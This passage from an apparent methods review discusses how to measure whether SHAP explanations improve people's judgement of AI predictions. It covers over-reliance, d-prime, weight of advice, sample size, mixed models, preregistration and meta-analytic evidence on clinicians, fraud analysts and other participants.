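2. Keep the real base rate, and calculate the sample size from the rarer outcome. At 15% fraud, 150 frauds per condition require 1,000 transactions. If that is too many, oversample fraud, tell the participants the rate in the sample, and report the share of frauds caught and of honest transactions declined. Readers can then reweight the results, as long as they remember that people may act differently at another rate.

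3. Offer every option that people have at work, including escalation, and decide in advance how to score it. It also helps to ask for an estimate of the probability of fraud, which separates analysts' judgement from their caution.

4. Agree on the cost of each kind of error with the organisation before collecting data. Repeat the analysis with higher and lower costs, and report the time that participants spend separately from any time charged for escalation.

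5. Calculate what simple rules would score on the same cases, such as approving everything, declining everything or following the model above a fixed score. If a rule that ignores the case beats the experts, check whether the measure reflects what the organisation wants from them.

6. Recruit the people who do the job. If there are only a few, randomise the cases, let everyone work in every condition, and rotate the order of the conditions between people. Show each person's results separately, so that readers can see whether an average comes from one analyst.

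7. Let participants practise with each display and tell them which practice cases they got wrong. Measure their decisions only after that, on new cases.

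## Measuring correct judgement separately from trust and acceptance

A SHAP chart can make people more accurate while making them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This happens when the model is usually right and the chart leads people to accept more of its predictions, including the wrong ones. Measuring only accuracy will show an improvement, and measuring only trust probably will too. Researchers can detect the loss only by separately counting how often people accept right predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

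### The formulas

Suppose a user accepts or rejects each of a model's predictions, of which $R$ are right and $W$ are wrong. The user accepts $A_R$ of the right predictions and $A_W$ of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | $(A_R + W - A_W)/(R+W)$ |
| Over-reliance | $A_W/W$ |
| Under-reliance | $(R-A_R)/R$ |
| Discrimination, as an acceptance gap | $A_R/R - A_W/W$ |
| Discrimination, as d-prime | $z(A_R/R) - z(A_W/W)$ |
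| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) |
| Self-reported trust | Average or total of the user's ratings |

The accuracy formula counts every rejected wrong prediction as a correct decision. This is accurate for yes-or-no outcomes, but with three or more possible answers, a participant can reject a wrong prediction and still pick another wrong answer.

D-prime comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice. The hit rate $H$ is the proportion of correct advice that users accept, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the proportion of incorrect advice that they accept. The theory assumes that each prediction seems more or less believable to the user, who accepts it if it passes a personal threshold. Correct predictions seem more believable on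 average, but some incorrect ones seem more believable than some correct ones. If believability follows a bell curve for each kind, and the curves have equal width, d-prime is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. This distance equals $z(H)-z(F)$, where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.50)=0$ and $z(0.80)=0.84$. Someone who accepts correct and incorrect predictions equally often has a d-prime of 0.

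The same two rates also give the position of the threshold, $c=-\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$. A lower $c$ means that the user needs less convincing.

Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the software advises six, and the doctor then orders five, the weight of advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. It would be 0.75 even if the patient needed only two units, because the formula does not include the right answer.

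### More accurate but less discerning

In this invented example, a model makes 100 predictions and 80 of them are right. The last column shows the results if the user accepted every prediction.

| | Without SHAP | With SHAP | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 76% | 80% |
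| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Acceptance gap | 20 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| D-prime | 0.59 | 0.44 | Undefined |
| Threshold $c$ | −0.55 | −1.06 | Undefined |

With SHAP, the user is four percentage points more accurate, but the acceptance gap has halved and d-prime has fallen. The user has therefore become more likely to accept the model's predictions and worse at judging which of them are correct.

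One way to see where the four points come from is to compare the user with someone who accepts the same number of predictions at random. Without SHAP, the user accepts 76 predictions, and a random choice of 76 would give an accuracy of 65.6% on average. With SHAP, the user accepts 88, and a random choice of 88 would give 72.8%. So accepting more predictions is worth 7.2 points by itself. The user's lead over random acceptance shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.2, which takes back 3.2 of them. If $\pi$ is the share of predictions that are right, this lead is always

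$$2\pi(1-\pi)\times\text{acceptance gap}$$

If a model is right 95% of the time, widening the gap by ten points adds less than one point to accuracy, so accuracy is a particularly poor measure of judgement when the model is very good. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation in terms of payoffs. It compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and splits their loss into a part from following the AI too often or too rarely and a part from failing to tell the cases apart.

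The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. SHAP raised the acceptance of right predictions by 10 points and of wrong ones by 20, so it improves accuracy only if right predictions outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. If half the predictions were right, the same changes would lower accuracy from 60% to 55%.

The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of possible accuracy at each acceptance rate, and shows that it narrows towards the AI's accuracy as people accept more predictions. In the invented example, a user who accepts 88 of the 100 predictions could be between 68% accurate (if all 12 rejected predictions were right) and 92% accurate (if all 12 were wrong).

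Overall accuracy can also hide a loss of discrimination in real data. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, overall accuracy was about 74% when the explanations were similar photographs and 73% when they were ingredient lists. But the acceptance gap was 41 points with the photographs and only 29 with the lists.

### The acceptance gap and d-prime can disagree

The acceptance gap is easy to explain, but it can shrink simply because someone lowers their threshold for accepting predictions. A user who already accepts 90% of right predictions has little room to accept more of them, but can still accept more wrong ones. If the user in the example had kept a d-prime of 0.59 and lowered their threshold until they accepted 90% of right predictions, they would also have accepted about 76% of wrong ones, a gap of 14 points. So the lower threshold accounts for a little over half of the fall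 from 20 points to 10, and poorer discrimination accounts for the rest.

D-prime removes the effect of the threshold only if the assumption about the two bell curves is roughly right. A single decision can also change it noticeably when there are few wrong predictions. If the user had accepted 15 wrong predictions with SHAP instead of 16, d-prime would have been 0.61, slightly higher than without SHAP. Reporting both measures lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the choice between them.

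A shift in people's decision threshold matters even when their accuracy doesn't change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI systems that recommend an answer with systems built around hypotheses for the user to assess. Participants had similar overall accuracy with both, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before they decided. Domain experts showed this shift too. In a fraud team, a lower threshold for accepting alerts would mean turning away more honest customers.

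D-prime has no finite value when someone accepts all the correct predictions or none of the incorrect ones, which often happens when each participant sees only a few cases. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

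This remedy can mislead when right predictions far outnumber wrong ones. For the user who accepts everything, it gives rates of 80.5/81 and 20.5/21 and a d-prime of 0.52, almost as high as that of the user without SHAP. Adding amounts in proportion to the number of cases avoids the problem. Here, that means adding 0.8 to the 80 accepted right predictions and 1.6 to their total, and adding 0.2 to the 20 accepted wrong predictions and 0.4 to their total. Both rates are then 99.0%, and d-prime is correctly 0.

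### Three meanings of over-reliance

If participants give a first answer before they see the AI's prediction, researchers can separate the predictions that changed participants' minds from those they already agreed with. Suppose the user without SHAP had behaved as follows.

| | First answer agreed | First answer differed, user switched | First answer differed, user did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
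| 80 right predictions | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 wrong predictions | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The user accepted 12 of the 20 wrong predictions, an over-reliance rate of 60%. But in ten of those 20 cases, the user had made the same mistake before seeing the prediction. The AI could mislead the user only in the other ten, and the user switched to the wrong answer in two of them, or 20%. Dividing those two switches by all 30 initial disagreements gives 7%. Researchers could call any of these figures "over-reliance", so the percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator.

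The table also shows that the user couldn't tell when the AI's advice was right. When the two disagreed, the user switched to the AI's answer in 20% of cases, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The whole acceptance gap comes from the user's first answers, which agreed with 75% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. If the user had ignored the AI and kept those answers, the gap would have been 25 points instead of 20.

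The gap can still be used to test SHAP. If researchers assign people to conditions at random, the groups with and without the chart have the same knowledge on average, so a difference between their gaps is due to the chart. But the gap does not measure how well people use advice, and it is hard to compare between studies whose participants differ in skill.

Studies that don't record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice can still estimate how often the AI changes people's minds if they have a control group that decides without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* does this by dividing the change in average decisions by the largest change the advice could have caused. For example, if 40% of people choose "fraud" on their own and 70% do so when the AI recommends it, the advice has raised the share by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 50%.

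### Which measures are standard

Research on AI advice has no agreed set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people rely on AI when they should. The most common measures were these.

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
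| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Share of decisions that agree with the AI | 8 |
| Share of disagreements in which people switch | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer disagreed with the AI | 5 |

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The user in the last example scores 20% on the first measure and 80% on the second. The case for using these measures is that you cannot use ordinary over- and under-reliance rates to tell a person who recognises good advice from one who happens to agree with it.

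Raees and Papangelis point out that neither agreement nor switching shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately, because both are measured without regard to whether the AI was right. They also find that 20 of the 22 studies collected subjective ratings, such as trust or confidence, and warn that these do not show how people rely on a system.

D-prime is not on Raees and Papangelis's list. It is well established in psychology and used in recent work on AI advice, but readers who know only the literature on explanations may not have met it. Weight of advice appears in one of the 22 studies, partly because most of them had participants choose between categories. These figures probably make the field as a whole look better than it is, since Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

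### Acceptance among 63 doctors

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, measured acceptance. Its participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about short patient cases before and after seeing advice from a decision support system. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. There were six cases per format, and the order of the formats was balanced between doctors.

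| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The figures for weight of advice, trust and satisfaction combine the averages for faculty, fellows and residents, weighted by group size. Trust and satisfaction are totals of several ratings.

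Everything in the table improves from left to right. Doctors moved further towards the advice with SHAP, and further still when the system also explained the result in clinical terms, perhaps because many clinicians find SHAP values hard to read. This is useful to a hospital that wants its staff to use a decision support system. If the system is better than its users on average, following it more closely may also benefit patients.

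But none of these outcomes compares a doctor's decision with the correct one. If all the advice was sound, doctors had no bad advice to reject. If some was unsound, a higher average weight of advice could mean that they also followed the bad advice more closely. The results therefore show greater acceptance but cannot show whether doctors' judgement improved.

Trust and behaviour did not always change together. Among doctors in surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 29.0 with SHAP and to 30.9 with the clinical explanation (p < 0.001 across the three formats), and satisfaction and usability also rose significantly. Their weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with SHAP and to 0.58 with the clinical explanation, but this change was not significant (p = 0.67). Only about 20 of the doctors worked in these departments, so the study could have missed a real change in behaviour. Still, someone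 who saw only the trust ratings would have concluded that explanations clearly influenced these doctors' decisions. The fraud analysts tested by Amarasinghe and colleagues also became more confident with some explanations without making better decisions.

Researchers can avoid the problem by including advice that they know to be bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, gave 19 intensive care physicians both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. This design lets researchers see whether an explanation changes how physicians respond to each kind.

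### Car prices and harmful switches

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested SHAP explanations with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing the AI's. SHAP values for a few features were shown to 102 participants, and the other 98 saw no explanation. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right.

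The underlying model, a random forest, was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce enough clear mistakes. They counted how often participants switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one (a helpful switch) or from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one (a harmful switch). On average, participants made 0.60 helpful switches and 1.00 harmful ones.

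After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how these ratings related to harmful switches.

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 (p = 0.045) |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 (p = 0.018) |
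| Through giving the AI responsibility | +0.217 (p = 0.001) |
| Total | +0.173 (p = 0.015) |

Matschak and colleagues interpret this as opposing effects of explanations. People who understand how the AI reached its answer can reject bad advice more easily, but they also trust the AI more and feel less responsible, which makes them less careful. In these data, the harmful effects outweigh the protective one.

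The interpretation is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the coefficients suggest. All four paths start from how transparent participants found the AI, but the researchers randomly assigned only the SHAP explanations. Participants rated the AI after making their decisions, so those who had followed it may have rated it as more transparent and competent to justify their choice. The protective effect appears only when the analysis compares people with equal levels of trust and attributed responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made harmful switches slightly more often.

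The randomised comparison is between people with and without SHAP. The correlation between seeing SHAP and harmful switches was 0.105, which implies about 1.14 harmful switches per person with SHAP and 0.85 without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more harmful switches per person with SHAP, so the data do not establish that SHAP caused harm. For helpful switches, the correlation was 0.039, which implies about 0.08 more per person with SHAP. If anything, SHAP made people switch more without making them better at choosing when to switch.

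The results for perceived transparency support the same conclusion. Its total effect on helpful switches was +0.174, practically the same as its effect on harmful ones. People who found the AI transparent followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. These total effects look more like greater compliance than a particular attraction to bad advice, although Matschak and colleagues emphasise that trust and responsibility did not significantly predict helpful switches.

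Because the model is right 50% of the time, participants have as many chances to accept a wrong prediction as to reject a right one. But people would soon stop using real software that was wrong half the time, and model errors that researchers produce by altering the data may be easier to notice than natural ones.

### Biased scores for job applicants

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) used numerical advice and found a clearer effect of explanations on how people respond to wrong outputs. The explanations were bar charts that the researchers made by hand, not SHAP output. They showed, on a scale from −2 to +2, how five features such as work experience and English skills had supposedly affected an applicant's score.

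The 218 participants rated from 0% to 100% how well six applicants fitted a job in insurance and finance. They saw each applicant's CV and the system's score. For three applicants, the score matched a rating that graduate students had agreed on in a preliminary study. For the other three, it was 40 points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% received 20%. Half the participants also saw the bar charts. The researchers had shifted the charts downwards to match the low scores.

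People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't (p = 0.003). For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. The researchers had expected the charts to expose the inaccurate scores. For example, a chart might show a negative bar for English skills when the applicant's English was fluent, an error people could notice by comparing the chart with the CV.

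Hunsicker and colleagues measured reliance as the distance between the participant's rating and the system's score. An ideal participant would have kept to the accurate scores and moved 40 points away from the inaccurate ones. Across both groups, participants moved about 15 points from accurate scores and 27 from inaccurate ones. This 12-point difference corresponds to the acceptance gap, but for numerical ratings, and it was smaller with the charts.

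Participants who saw charts followed inaccurate scores more closely than those who didn't. Trust ratings would not have revealed this, since they hardly differed between the two groups, even for the inaccurate scores. The charts also made participants feel that they understood the system better, with an average rating of 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 without charts.

The finding needs replication because it comes from an exploratory analysis. The study did not support the hypothesis that explanations would make inaccurate scores more surprising to participants. The paper reports F = 7.40 for the test of whether the charts' effect depended on accuracy, which corresponds to p of about 0.007, not the printed p < 0.001. That is still reasonably strong evidence for an unplanned result, but it concerns six applicants and errors that all went in the same direction. The finding is indirectly relevant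 to SHAP because SHAP bars, like the study's charts, add up to the model's score, so when the score is too low they also show reasons for the low score.

### A minimum set of outcomes

A study of whether SHAP helps people judge predictions should report at least the following for each condition:

- **The four counts.** These are the right and wrong predictions that people accepted and rejected. Readers can calculate accuracy, over-reliance, under-reliance and both measures of discrimination from them, and use a different definition if they prefer. The counts take up two lines of a table, and there is no good reason to leave them out.
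- **Accuracy beside the model's own accuracy.** This shows whether participants would have done better by accepting everything.
- **The change in discrimination.** Researchers should give the acceptance gap and d-prime with and without SHAP, an interval for each difference, and the threshold $c$. They should choose the main measure before collecting data.
- **Responses to disagreement, if participants gave a first answer.** These are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, with the number of cases behind each. For numerical estimates, weight of advice does the same job if researchers report it separately for good and bad advice, along with how far the final estimates are from the truth.
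- **Trust, confidence and satisfaction under their own names.** They are useful for deciding whether people will want to use a system, but a rise in any of them is not evidence of better judgement.

A single regression can test the change in d-prime. A probit model predicts whether a person accepts a prediction from whether it is right, whether SHAP is on the screen, and the combination of the two:

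$$z(P(\text{accept}))=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{right}+\beta_2\,\text{SHAP}+\beta_3\,(\text{right}\times\text{SHAP})$$

Both variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is d-prime without SHAP, and $\beta_3$ is the change in d-prime when people also see the chart. If SHAP helps people recognise mistakes, $\beta_3$ should be positive. In the invented example, $\beta_1$ is 0.59 and $\beta_3$ is −0.15. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much more readily people accept wrong predictions with SHAP, and is also 0.59.

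## Sample size, repeated judgements and the meaning of a null result

A study with ten participants will nearly always find no significant difference between SHAP and no SHAP, whether or not the charts help people. A null result is informative only if the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. This depends on how many people took part, how many cases they judged, and above all how many of the predictions were wrong.

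### How many wrong predictions a study needs

Suppose people reject 40% of a model's wrong predictions without SHAP, and a researcher wants to know whether the chart raises this to 50%. The study's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if the improvement is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a two-sided significance level of 5%. For two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard formula for the number of judgements in each condition is

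$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For proportions of 40% and 50%, the result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or 385 judgements.

Only judgements of wrong predictions count towards the 385. If one prediction in five is wrong, participants have to make about 1,900 judgements in each condition to reach that number.

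| Wrong predictions rejected with SHAP (40% without) | Wrong predictions needed per condition | All predictions, if 1 in 5 is wrong | All predictions, if 1 in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,531 | 7,655 | 30,620 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,925 | 7,700 |
| 60% | 95 | 475 | 1,900 |

Halving the improvement that a study aims to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs. A study that uses the acceptance gap as its main measure needs slightly more data, because the share of right predictions that people accept is uncertain too. If people accept 80% of right predictions in both conditions, detecting a gap that is 10 points wider takes about 450 wrong predictions per condition, or 2,240 predictions in all.

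### Many answers from the same person

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent of the others, but someone who trusts software will tend to accept one prediction after another. Forty answers from one such person contain less information than one answer each from forty people. The usual correction is the design effect,

$$\text{DE}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of relevant answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. The required number of judgements is multiplied by DE, and the standard error by its square root.

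If each participant judges 20 predictions, four of them wrong, and $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. The study then needs 616 judgements of wrong predictions per condition instead of 385, or 154 people instead of 97. Doubling the workload to 40 predictions per person reduces this only to 116 people. However many predictions each person judges, the number of people can't fall below 385 × 0.2 = 77. The fraud experiments had an extreme form of this problem, because they had only three analysts and more transactions could not make up for that.

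When every participant works both with and without SHAP, a person's general readiness to accept predictions cancels out. The chart may still help some people more than others, so the relevant correlation is between a person's paired differences. It is usually smaller than the correlation between their individual judgements, but not necessarily zero.

This affects the best-known null result on SHAP, the equivalence test by Weerts and colleagues. They treated all 978 pairs of answers as independent, although the pairs came from only 102 students, about 9.6 each. The implied gain was 1.22 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.18. The right-hand column below is a recalculation, not a published result, and assumes a correlation of 0.1 between a student's paired differences. This gives a design effect of 1 + 8.6 × 0.1 = 1.86, which raises the standard error to 1.18 × √1.86 = 1.61.

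| | Independent pairs | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.18 points | 1.61 points |
| Distance from the +5 margin | 3.20 standard errors | 2.35 standard errors |
| One-sided p | below 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 90% interval | −0.7 to +3.2 | −1.4 to +3.9 |
| 99% interval | −1.8 to +4.3 | −2.9 to +5.4 |

The equivalence test now fails at the study's own threshold of 0.005 but still passes at 0.05. It fails at 0.005 when the correlation exceeds about 0.06, and at 0.05 when the correlation exceeds about 0.32. The paper does not report the correlation, but anyone with the raw data could quickly calculate it. A gain of 5 points still looks unlikely for those students on those alerts, but the evidence is weaker than "p < 0.001" suggests.

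### Ten cases are a small sample of cases

The students all judged the same ten alerts, a small sample of those a model could raise. If the chart's effect varies from alert to alert, recruiting more students would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only ten.

Suppose the true effect of the chart varies between alerts with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average effect over ten randomly chosen alerts would then typically differ from the average over all alerts by 5/√10 = 1.6 points, however many people took part. Adding this to the uncertainty about students raises the standard error from 1.61 to about 2.3 and moves the upper end of the 90% interval from +3.9 to +4.9, barely inside the margin. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would extend past the margin and the result would no longer show equivalence. The 2019 result therefore supports a claim about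 those ten alerts much better than a claim about alerts in general.

Mixed models handle both kinds of sampling in one analysis. For person $i$ and case $j$, such a model can be written as

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}_{ij})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{SHAP}_{ij}+(u_i+a_i\,\text{SHAP}_{ij})+(v_j+b_j\,\text{SHAP}_{ij})$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect of the chart, $u_i$ is how skilled the person is, and $v_j$ is how easy the case is. The term $a_i$ is how much more or less the chart helps this person than it does on average, and $b_j$ is the same difference for this case. Treating people and cases as random means assuming they are samples from larger groups and estimating how much each group varies. The interval for $\beta_1$ then applies to new people and new cases.

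*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) used a model of this type with the terms $u_i$ and $v_j$. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, with AI recommendations and either low or high stakes. The AI was wrong about 12 of the 40 pictures, so the findings on over-reliance come from only those pictures.

A researcher who tests the same people with and without the SHAP chart should also include $a_i$ and $b_j$, which let the chart's effect vary between people and between cases. Leaving them out assumes that the effect is always the same, which makes the interval too narrow. But a mixed model can't make up for a shortage of cases. Ten cases provide very little data for estimating how much the effect varies between them.

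The easiest remedy is to give each participant a different random selection from a large pool of cases. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of explanations written by a large language model. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases drawn from a pool of 46, with equal numbers of the two correct answers. This took participants no longer than judging a fixed set of 20 would have. A pool of several hundred would be even better, provided the analysis includes terms for the cases. The study compared average accuracy per participant, which accounts for repeated answers from one person but not for the cases that participants share.

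### How small is negligible?

The margin of an equivalence test should be the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision. One way to find it is to compare costs. Suppose the chart adds 10 seconds per alert and an analyst's time costs $36 an hour, so each chart costs 10 cents. If a wrong decision costs $5 on average, the chart pays for itself once it prevents one wrong decision in 50 alerts, a gain of 2 percentage points. If a wrong decision costs $50, a gain of 0.2 points is enough, and hardly any user study could show that the true effect is smaller.

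Narrower equivalence margins require more judgements. The figures below give the number needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence at the 5% level if SHAP makes no difference at all. The first design assumes that about 14% of answers change from right to wrong or the reverse, as in the 2019 experiment, and the second assumes 60% accuracy. Neither calculation includes a design effect.

| Margin | Same person judges each alert twice | Separate groups |
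|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 480 pairs | about 1,640 per condition |
| 2 points | about 3,000 pairs | about 10,300 per condition |

The margin also has to match the main measure. When a model is right 80% of the time, each extra point in the acceptance gap adds 0.32 points to people's accuracy, if they accept the same number of predictions overall. A 2-point margin for accuracy therefore corresponds to a margin of about 6 points for the acceptance gap.

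The two sides of the margin need not be equal. A hospital might reasonably accept missing a gain of 3 points but not a loss of 3 points. A company deciding whether to add SHAP only needs to know whether the gain could be worth the cost, so the upper limit is enough. If the chart is already in use and the question is whether it does harm, the lower limit matters more.

A margin also helps interpret significant results. If the interval in a large study runs from +0.5 to +2 points and the margin is 3 points, the gain is statistically significant but too small to matter.

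### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. For a study of SHAP, the plan should name the main measure, the margin, the number of people and of wrong predictions, the rules for excluding data, and the statistical model. Choosing any of these after seeing the answers can turn a null result into a positive one, or the reverse. For example, Johnson excluded eight of 60 participants, seven of them for low engagement, and Marusich and colleagues excluded 145 of 6,400 answers for being unusually slow. Neither exclusion is suspicious, but readers can be sure of that only if the researchers set the rule before collecting the data.

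Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Johnson predicted that participants would accept fewer of the AI's mistakes when more was at stake, but found that they accepted more of them. Without a written prediction, Johnson could easily have presented this result as the expected effect of pressure.

Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44). They conclude that the explanations "did not meaningfully impact decision accuracy". That may be true, but a p-value cannot establish it. To support the claim, they would need a confidence interval for the difference that falls within a margin too small to matter. In separate exploratory analyses, they found signs that the more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.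 This justifies another study with that ability as the main measure, but it would be a mistake to cite the finding as if it had been the main hypothesis.

Measuring many outcomes creates a similar problem. If SHAP has no effect and a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by lowering the threshold for each test to 0.005. At that threshold, a study would need 653 wrong predictions per condition, instead of 385, to detect the rise from 40% to 50% in the share of mistakes that people reject.

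A strict threshold makes it harder to claim that SHAP helps, so a non-significant result is even weaker evidence that it doesn't. A better plan is to choose one main outcome, test it at 5%, and report the others as secondary results with confidence intervals.

### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis can help with small samples by combining the results of many studies. Studies use different tasks, so researchers convert each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. Hedges' g is this measure corrected for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point.

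*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included nine articles. It compared AI advice plus explanations with AI advice alone in 11 studies, counting each experimental treatment as a study. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) repeated the analysis with 27 reports containing 33 studies. Both also compared AI advice plus explanations with no help and found much larger gains (0.59 and 0.52), but most of that presumably comes from the advice.

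Two other meta-analyses, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) and *AutoAnalysis* (2026), instead compare people working with AI against whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* uses a pipeline of AI agents to find papers, extract the results and update the estimate as new studies appear.

| | Comparison | Data | Effect (95% interval) |
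|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explanation against AI advice alone | 11 studies, 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Explanation against AI advice alone | 68 comparisons, 7,706 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| *AutoAnalysis* | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Updated automatically | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

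The first two estimates are nearly the same, but Haag's is statistically significant because it is based on far more data. An effect of 0.09 would be worth about one percentage point of accuracy if the standard deviation between people is 10 points. A single study would need around 1,940 people per condition to have 80% power to detect it. So even if explanations do help a little, one would expect a string of non-significant results from studies of ordinary size.

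Even the small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer significant (p = 0.38). Even the low-risk group includes studies for which the only concern was a missing study protocol, which Haag allowed because preregistration is uncommon in many research areas.

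An average can also be close to zero when there are large effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably lie, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. In Haag's data, about half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce, but most of that excess came from five unusual comparisons.

Very little of this evidence is about SHAP. Schemmer and colleagues list no treatment under that name, although the feature-importance chart that Zhang and colleagues tested on nine people was a SHAP chart. Schemmer and colleagues also count confidence scores as explanations, which blurs the comparison that matters for SHAP, between explanations and confidence scores.

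At least two of Haag's 27 reports used SHAP. One, on furniture prices, had no group with AI advice alone, so it couldn't contribute to the estimate of 0.09. In that study, LIME significantly improved decisions compared with no help, but SHAP did not. The other report tested SHAP and three other feature attribution methods on reoffending and credit ratings, and the effect on accuracy depended on the method. Feature attributions as a group had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), which did not differ significantly from the effects of other types of explanation.

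Both meta-analyses also left out studies in which the same people worked with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect the other. This excludes the alert-processing experiments and both fraud experiments, so the pooled figures omit much of the direct evidence on SHAP. Citing these experiments alongside the pooled figures therefore doesn't count the same data twice.

The negative effects in the last two rows of the table mean that, on average, people working with the AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. They do not mean that explanations make people worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining the two when people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

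*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the same 370 effect sizes. By its count, only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after each case, so participants could rarely learn from their mistakes. The effect was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when people had explanations but no such feedback, and +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) when they had both.

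This is a promising lead, but the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Still, the possibility that feedback helps limits what we can conclude from the null results. Most of them come from people who saw an unfamiliar explanation for a single session and never found out when it had misled them. They may not apply to a fraud analyst who uses SHAP every day for a year and learns which transactions were fraudulent.

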